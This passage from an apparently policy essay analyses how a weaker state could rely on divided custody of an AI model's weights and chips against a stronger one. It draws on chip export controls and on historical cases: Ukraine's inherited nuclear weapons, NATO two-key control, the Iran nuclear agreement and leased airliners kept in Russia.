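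Publishing the design may help a little. Nvidia released the code for the software that customers install, so anyone can check what data it collects. But the code doesn't show what the chip itself might do, so it won't satisfy a state that suspects the hardware. The proposal to put two guarantee processors in every chip, one from each bloc, addresses this suspicion more directly, though nobody has tried it with two hostile governments.

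Chinese companies, meanwhile, kept trying to buy American chips. Alibaba and ByteDance commented on the conditions that the United States planned to attach to sales of Nvidia's H200. According to a congressional summary of an Nvidia lawyer's testimony, the Commerce Department sent its draft conditions to Nvidia, Nvidia asked its Chinese customers for their views, and the lawyer passed these on to American officials. Nobody has established whether the department accepted any of the changes they suggested.

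The restricted side complained about the controls and worked on replacements while it kept buying. A strong principal may well do the same. It could accept controlled chips while they were the best available, and it would appear to comply until its own factories were ready. B would learn more from watching those factories than from A's willingness to sign an agreement.

### Rules that one state can change

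The United States has also changed its rules often. In December 2025, it decided to allow sales of the H200 to China. Less than a year later, Nvidia had stopped selling it there, and Congress was close to banning sales of more advanced chips for at least 18 months. China had no vote on these changes, which came from American politics.

Chip makers did have some influence. Nvidia raised its lobbying spending from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, as CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push* reports. In 2025 it also led a campaign, with White House support, that kept an earlier bill on chip sales out of the defence package. A manufacturer that loses sales when controls become stricter has a conflict of interest as a custodian. If A is its largest customer, it may want loose controls on A even without pressure from A's government.

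The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger role in reviewing export rules, which could make it harder for a future president to relax them. B wants a stronger version of this, a promise that binds whoever holds power next. But a later Congress could repeal the law. A foreign state that relied on it would get a slower process and perhaps some warning, but it could not veto a change.

The Match Act raises a different problem for B, which was counting on A's dependence on other countries for advanced chips. Under this bill, American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan about the chipmaking machines they sell to China, then impose controls that apply outside the United States. If that works, a strong state can direct part of the supply chain without owning it, so B can't count on a supplier's independence just because its factory is in another country.

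The bill's supporters have made some concessions. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, from servicing certain equipment already in China. The current version lets them do so with American permission. The allies therefore have some bargaining power, but the bill's history so far doesn't show whether they could refuse altogether.

### When the strong party is the developer's own government

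A government can restrict a finished model as well as a chip. In June 2026, a US export restriction suspended Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. The suspension ended on 1 July, so it lasted a month at most. If A's government could suspend the guarantor this way, it wouldn't need the custodians' approval, because it wouldn't be changing the weights. In the earlier example, a month without the guarantor would delay about 8 of the project's 100 units a year. B could limit the damage with a working copy outside A's jurisdiction, if the custodians there could run it without the developer's help.

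A developer can also try to restrict its government. Early in 2026, Anthropic and the US defence department clashed over limits on the department's use of the company's models. But Anthropic was one of the four AI companies with government contracts mentioned earlier, and one supplier's refusal adds almost nothing to the exit delay unless its rivals refuse too.

Some published security rules for AI companies require more than one person to approve access to a model's weights. Against a thief, this works like a k-of-n threshold. Suppose an outsider has a 1% chance of bribing any given employee. If one employee can copy the weights alone, the outsider has a 1% chance of getting them. If two employees must approve and they decide independently, the chance falls to 1 in 10,000.

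The second approval adds very little protection against the company's own management or government. Both employees work for the same employer, which can replace them or rewrite the rule. Both are also subject to the same courts, so one order to the company can reach them both. B should therefore count the whole company as one custodian, however many internal approvals it requires.

The two-person rule is still worth having within each custodian. Suppose five independent organizations hold shares of the guarantor's key, and each needs two employees to release its share. To collect four shares, A has to corrupt at least eight people instead of four, or pressure the leaders of four organizations.

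## What earlier cases of divided custody show

Controls on AI chips are too new to show what happens when a state seriously tries to escape them. Earlier cases are more useful, because states have often held something valuable that they couldn't fully use without someone else's cooperation. The four cases are the Soviet nuclear weapons that Ukraine inherited in 1991, American nuclear weapons on allied bases in Europe, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, and the foreign-owned airliners that Russia kept in 2022.

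| | Ukraine | US weapons in Europe | Iran | Airliners in Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the object | Ukraine | US troops on allied bases | Iran | Russian airlines |
| Who held the means of using it | Russia, which had the codes | The US had the codes, allies many of the aircraft and missiles | Iran, but with too little equipment and uranium for a quick bomb | Foreign manufacturers, which supplied parts and support |
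| Time needed for exit | Months to break the codes, years to build a lasting arsenal | Secret | About a year at first, later under two weeks | None |
| What the others did | Threatened, paid and made promises | Kept guards there and improved the locks | Disagreed for years, then used force and sanctions | Cut off parts and service |
| How it ended | The last warheads left in 1996 | American bombs are still there | The agreement collapsed | Russia kept most of the aircraft and paid for some |

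### Weapons without the codes

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its soil. *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn, 2022) lists 176 long-range missiles with 1,240 warheads, 44 bombers with about 600 cruise missiles, and about 2,600 shorter-range weapons. But Ukraine couldn't launch the long-range missiles, because the codes were in Moscow.

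According to *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), a launch crew needed a 12-digit code from the top leadership to open the lock and had three tries to enter it before the system shut them out. A computer testing a billion codes a second would get through all trillion possibilities in 17 minutes, so the protection came from the limit of three tries. Someone with the missile in their possession could work on getting round that limit. Blair (1992), in *Break-Up of the U.S.S.R*, warns that almost any such safeguard can be bypassed eventually.

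Estimates of that time vary widely. TIME reported a Russian calculation that Ukraine would need six months to a year to decipher the codes. The Kyiv Independent cites a 1990s estimate that Ukraine could have restored its nuclear potential in five to seven years. The two figures probably measure different things, since deciphering codes is much quicker than building the industry to maintain an arsenal. The Russians may also have preferred a low figure because it made removing the weapons look more urgent.

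Even with the codes, Ukraine would have had trouble aiming the missiles at Russia. According to SIPRI, the SS-24, which was made in Ukraine, couldn't hit anything closer than about 2,000 km, and Moscow is about 1,000 km from the Ukrainian base. The SS-19 could hit closer targets, but it was a Russian missile with toxic liquid fuel, and Ukraine couldn't maintain it properly. Aiming either missile at new targets probably required satellite measurements that Ukraine didn't have. Ukraine might have turned the warheads into simple aircraft bombs, but SIPRI considers this roundabout for a country that had most of what it needed to build such bombs from scratch.

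The warheads also needed regular maintenance. Russia stopped providing it in early 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine Warheads Risk Catastrophe, Russian Says*. Yuri Kostenko, Ukraine's environment minister, told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that Russia was withholding maintenance to force Ukraine to hand over the weapons. TIME reported instead that Ukraine no longer let the Russian engineers in. Either way, Ukraine couldn't easily replace the engineers. An account in *Russia in Global Affairs* says emergency work on a warhead had to take place at the manufacturer's site.

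Russia depended on Ukraine too, because a Ukrainian factory serviced some of the missiles deployed in Russia. Budjeryn says the head of a Ukrainian missile design bureau proposed using this service to obtain Russian maintenance for the warheads. But in January 1993, Russia and the United States signed a treaty to give up land-based missiles with multiple warheads, which were Ukraine's speciality. *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025) includes the argument that Russia used this treaty to end its dependence on Ukrainian industry. B should expect the same from A. If A relies on B for a component, A can learn to make it or switch to a system that doesn't use it.

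### Who really had custody

Having nuclear weapons on its soil gave Ukraine some power to obstruct a launch, but no power to use the weapons itself. Its president, Leonid Kravchuk, wanted at least to be able to stop a launch. Budjeryn reports that his engineers couldn't add a "blocking button" without Russia's consent. According to Blair, he could instead cut communications at the army headquarters through which Moscow's orders normally passed, although Moscow could bypass it in an emergency. SIPRI mentions a simpler method, parking a truck on the roof of a missile silo.

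It didn't even give Ukraine's leaders full control over where the weapons went. In early 1992, Kravchuk suspended the transfer of short-range weapons to Russia when it was about half complete. Russian officials threatened that the remaining weapons might be destroyed where they were. Budjeryn writes that the transfers resumed in April, after Kravchuk and Russian president Boris Yeltsin agreed on how to verify that Russia was dismantling the warheads. But Pifer and colleagues also give an account in which Ukraine's defence ministry, then under heavy Russian influence, resumed the transfers without the consent of Ukraine's civilian leaders. A former Ukrainian officer told RFE/RL that soldiers obeyed when their commanders said the matter had been settled.

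Historians still disagree about who guarded the long-range warheads in storage. Ukrainian officials told Steven Pifer, an American diplomat in the negotiations, in 1993 that only Ukrainians guarded them, and retired Russian officers later told him the same. Budjeryn's book suggests that a department of the Russian defence ministry controlled the storage sites. If A and B divide custody of a guarantor, they should therefore settle who employs the guards and whose orders the guards follow, as well as whose territory the machines are on.

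Moscow also divided its own control over the weapons. SIPRI describes a system that combined codes from the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff, so that none of them could authorize a launch alone. All three worked for the same government in the same city, and during the attempted coup of August 1991, the chief of the general staff may have had access to all three sets of codes for a day or two.

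Ukraine never seriously tried to break the codes, so nobody knows how well the locks would have held. War on the Rocks argues that Ukrainian industry could have taken direct control of parts of the arsenal. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Russian officials said they would treat any interference with the command systems as a direct military threat. Six months would have given Russia plenty of time to respond.

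### Uranium for fuel

Most Ukrainian leaders cared more about getting good compensation for the weapons than about keeping them. Budjeryn finds that Kravchuk and others claimed Ukraine owned the weapons mainly because ownership would entitle it to compensation. In February 1993, the foreign ministry advised giving them up because it thought keeping them had doubtful benefits and would have very bad diplomatic consequences.

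In January 1994, Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that Ukraine would send the long-range warheads to Russia, which would pay for the uranium in them with fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations. SIPRI puts the value of this compensation at about $1 billion. The United States would help pay for dismantling the missiles and bombers. In March it doubled its aid to $700 million, half for disarmament and half for economic reform.

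Ukraine insisted on receiving the fuel at the same pace as it gave up the warheads. The first 360 warheads left in four trainloads of about 90, and Russia delivered 100 tonnes of fuel. There were about 1,900 long-range warheads in all, so each train carried about 5% of them, for which Ukraine was due roughly $50 million. If Russia had stopped paying, Ukraine could have kept the remaining warheads and lost little. The last warheads left in June 1996.

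Ukraine also received a promise that was much harder to exchange in instalments. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain gave Ukraine security assurances. Russia broke its commitments by seizing Crimea in 2014 and again by invading the rest of Ukraine in 2022, long after Ukraine had given up the weapons that had made the others willing to bargain. Pifer and colleagues point out that the memorandum didn't say what would happen if a signatory broke it.

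This is the power shift problem that Patell and Guest describe. Exchanging in small steps worked because each side could stop if the other did. But it couldn't protect Ukraine after the last step, when Ukraine had nothing left to withhold and Russia still had to keep its promise every year. B should therefore avoid a bargain in which it gives up its leverage early in return for A's good behaviour later.

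Ukraine may still have been right to give up the weapons. Pifer argues that it would have lost American and European support by keeping them while its economy was shrinking, and that it lacked the infrastructure to maintain a nuclear force.

### American weapons in Europe

From the late 1950s, the United States placed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies under an arrangement often called two-key control. The clearest example was the Thor missile. Britain operated 60 Thors from bases in England, and launching one with a nuclear warhead required one key held by a British officer and another by an American.

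Either country could therefore prevent a launch, so this was one of the few cases in which a weaker state held a veto over a superpower's weapons. The United States accepted this because it needed British territory. Thor had a range of only about 2,400 km, and America had hardly any missiles that could reach the Soviet Union from home. By 1963 it had plenty, and the Thors went out of service. The British key had worked as designed, but it had no effect on the missiles that replaced Thor.

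Elsewhere, allies often owned the aircraft or missiles while American troops guarded the warheads. At the end of 1960, members of Congress visiting European bases saw allied planes loaded with American bombs, with little more than a single American sentry to stop an unauthorized take-off. The United States responded by developing the locks mentioned earlier, permissive action links, which open only with the right code. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered them for the weapons in Europe. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes.

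The locks gave the United States more time to respond, but it still kept its own troops beside the weapons. That mattered in July 2016, when some Turkish officers tried to overthrow their government. American bombs were thought to be in underground vaults at Incirlik, a base in southern Turkey. The authorities cut off the base's outside power for days and arrested its Turkish commander. Nobody is known to have tried to take the bombs. How long the locks would have resisted a determined host is secret.

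No host country has ever seized these weapons, but that may have little to do with the locks. The hosts were allies who relied on American protection and would have lost it by stealing a bomb. France wanted more independence and built its own bomb, which it tested in 1960. When France left NATO's military command in 1966, the United States took back the warheads it had been keeping for French forces in Germany, but by then France had its own nuclear bombers. Similarly, A doesn't need to break the guarantor's locks if it can build a substitute.

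### Iran and the one-year warning

The Iran agreement was designed around an exit delay. Its negotiators called the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb its "breakout time". Before the agreement, this was two or three months. Iran agreed to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and to give up almost all of its enriched uranium. That raised the breakout time to about a year, and turning the uranium into a working bomb would have taken longer still. International inspectors would warn the other parties if Iran began to cheat.

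If Iran broke the agreement, the snapback mechanism described earlier could restore the old United Nations sanctions. The Security Council had 30 days to prevent this, but any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the attempt, so Russia and China couldn't protect Iran.

All of this was meant to restrain Iran, but the United States left first. President Trump withdrew in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. He needed no preparation, and the agreement had no penalty for leaving, because snapback could only restore sanctions on Iran. Britain, France and Germany wanted to save the agreement, but they couldn't persuade their companies to stay in Iran. The restored American sanctions would have cut those companies off from American banks and customers, which mattered more to them than their business in Iran.

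Iran kept to the limits for another year and then began to exceed them a little at a time. It accumulated more uranium, enriched it further and installed better centrifuges. In early 2023, an American official put the breakout time at about 12 days. Iran had removed nearly all of the delay without making the sudden dash that the delay was meant to expose. Each step was visible, but none seemed serious enough for the Europeans to give up on negotiations.

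The United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, but most members of the Security Council refused to recognize the attempt because Washington had already left the agreement. Britain, France and Germany waited until August 2025, shortly before their right to use snapback was due to expire. By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The sanctions returned in late September, though Russia and China called them legally void. Unlike the automatic degradation discussed earlier, snapback needed a state to trigger it and other states to enforce it.

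For A and B, a long exit delay is therefore not enough if A can shorten it gradually. Suppose A needs 12 months to build a substitute and cuts that time by one month every quarter, through steps that each look harmless. After two years, A needs only four months. B should decide in advance how short the delay may become before it responds, instead of judging each step separately.

### Airliners without spare parts

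When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian airlines were flying about 500 aircraft, worth roughly $10 billion, that belonged to foreign leasing companies. European sanctions required the companies to end their leases by 28 March. The companies wanted their aircraft back, but in mid-March Russia passed a law that let its airlines register the planes in Russia and keep flying them.

The owners were well protected legally, because Russia had joined an international treaty that helps owners recover leased aircraft quickly. But inside Russia, enforcing the treaty depended on Russian courts and airports. The owners recovered some aircraft that were abroad, and most of the rest stayed in Russia. The exit delay was zero, because an airline that already has the aircraft, pilots and fuel can fly the next day.

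Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying Russian airlines with parts and technical support. The airlines took parts from some planes to repair others, bought more through intermediaries in other countries, and sent at least one Airbus to Iran for maintenance. Their passenger numbers fell from about 111 million in 2021 to 95 million in 2022, but returned to about 111 million by 2024. The cut-off made flying more expensive, less convenient and probably less safe, but didn't stop it. Many of the aircraft also couldn't fly to countries where their owners might seize them.

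These problems gave Russia a reason to compensate some of the owners. From 2023, it used state money to fund insurance settlements with several leasing companies, which gave up their claims to the aircraft in return. In the first large settlement, the Irish company AerCap received $645 million for 17 planes and some spare engines. Losing parts and service didn't make Russia return the aircraft, but it may have helped the owners get paid for some of them.

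### What bound the parties

In all four cases, delay helped only to the extent that somebody was ready to act. Russia threatened to respond and the United States offered Ukraine money, so even a six-month delay could have made breaking the codes unattractive. Iran faced a one-year delay, but after 2018 the other parties no longer agreed on how to use it. Many governments supported the leasing companies, but because there was no delay, they could only punish Russia after it had the aircraft.

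Dependence on supplies seems to have constrained Ukraine more than it constrained Russia's airlines. Ukraine needed services for its warheads that only Russia was likely to provide, while the airlines needed parts that thousands of firms around the world could buy and resell. B should therefore consider how many other sources A has for a supply, as well as how badly A needs it. Very few factories make advanced chips, but the smuggling cases showed that the chips pass through many intermediaries afterwards.

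Locks and supply cutoffs also work at different times. A lock is most effective on the first day and weakens as the other side works on it. Losing a supply does little harm at first, but the harm grows as stocks run out. Suppose A has enough spare chips to last two years. If it can break the guarantor's locks in six months, it has 18 months to find another supplier while neither measure holds it back. Locks that lasted two years would leave no such gap. B may therefore do better with a moderately strong lock and a supply that A can't stockpile than with a very strong version of either alone.

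None of the four cases shows the strongest party being bound for long when it wanted to leave. Russia broke its promises to Ukraine, and the United States left the Iran agreement with little immediate harm to itself. Britain's key to the Thor missiles did bind the United States, but only while the Americans needed British bases. The stronger party controlled the locks in Ukraine and on NATO bases, and used them to restrain a weaker one. These cases are evidence that a lock can help a stronger party restrain a weaker one, but the weaker party needs a lock that restrains the stronger.

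Four cases can't prove much, particularly when everybody knows how they ended. Agreements that quietly restrained a strong state may have attracted less attention. Each outcome also had several causes. Belarus and Kazakhstan also inherited Soviet weapons under Moscow's control, but gave them up with much less argument than Ukraine did. Pifer and colleagues cite the two countries' better relations with Russia as an important reason. So the codes alone can't explain why Ukraine bargained so hard or why it eventually agreed.

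### Warheads can't be copied

The comparison with AI is weakest on copying. When a train took 90 warheads to Russia, Ukraine had 90 fewer, but A could return the guarantor's weights and keep a copy. Copying would also defeat an exchange in instalments, because B couldn't take back the parts it had already sent if A stopped paying.

Copying also removes a protection that a physical lock can provide, which is a limit on wrong guesses. A missile crew was locked out after entering three wrong codes, but a thief with a copy of the encrypted weights can try any number of keys on any number of computers without anyone noticing. Modern keys are long enough to make such guessing hopeless. Stored weights may therefore be safer than a warhead with a 12-digit code, but they lose this protection when a machine decrypts them to run the model.

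Weights don't need maintenance either. A stolen warhead or airliner gradually becomes less reliable without service from its maker, whereas a stolen model will work as well in ten years as it does today, though newer models may be far better by then. Chips do wear out, so if B wants to make A depend on a continuing supply, it will have to be a supply of chips or of something else outside the model.
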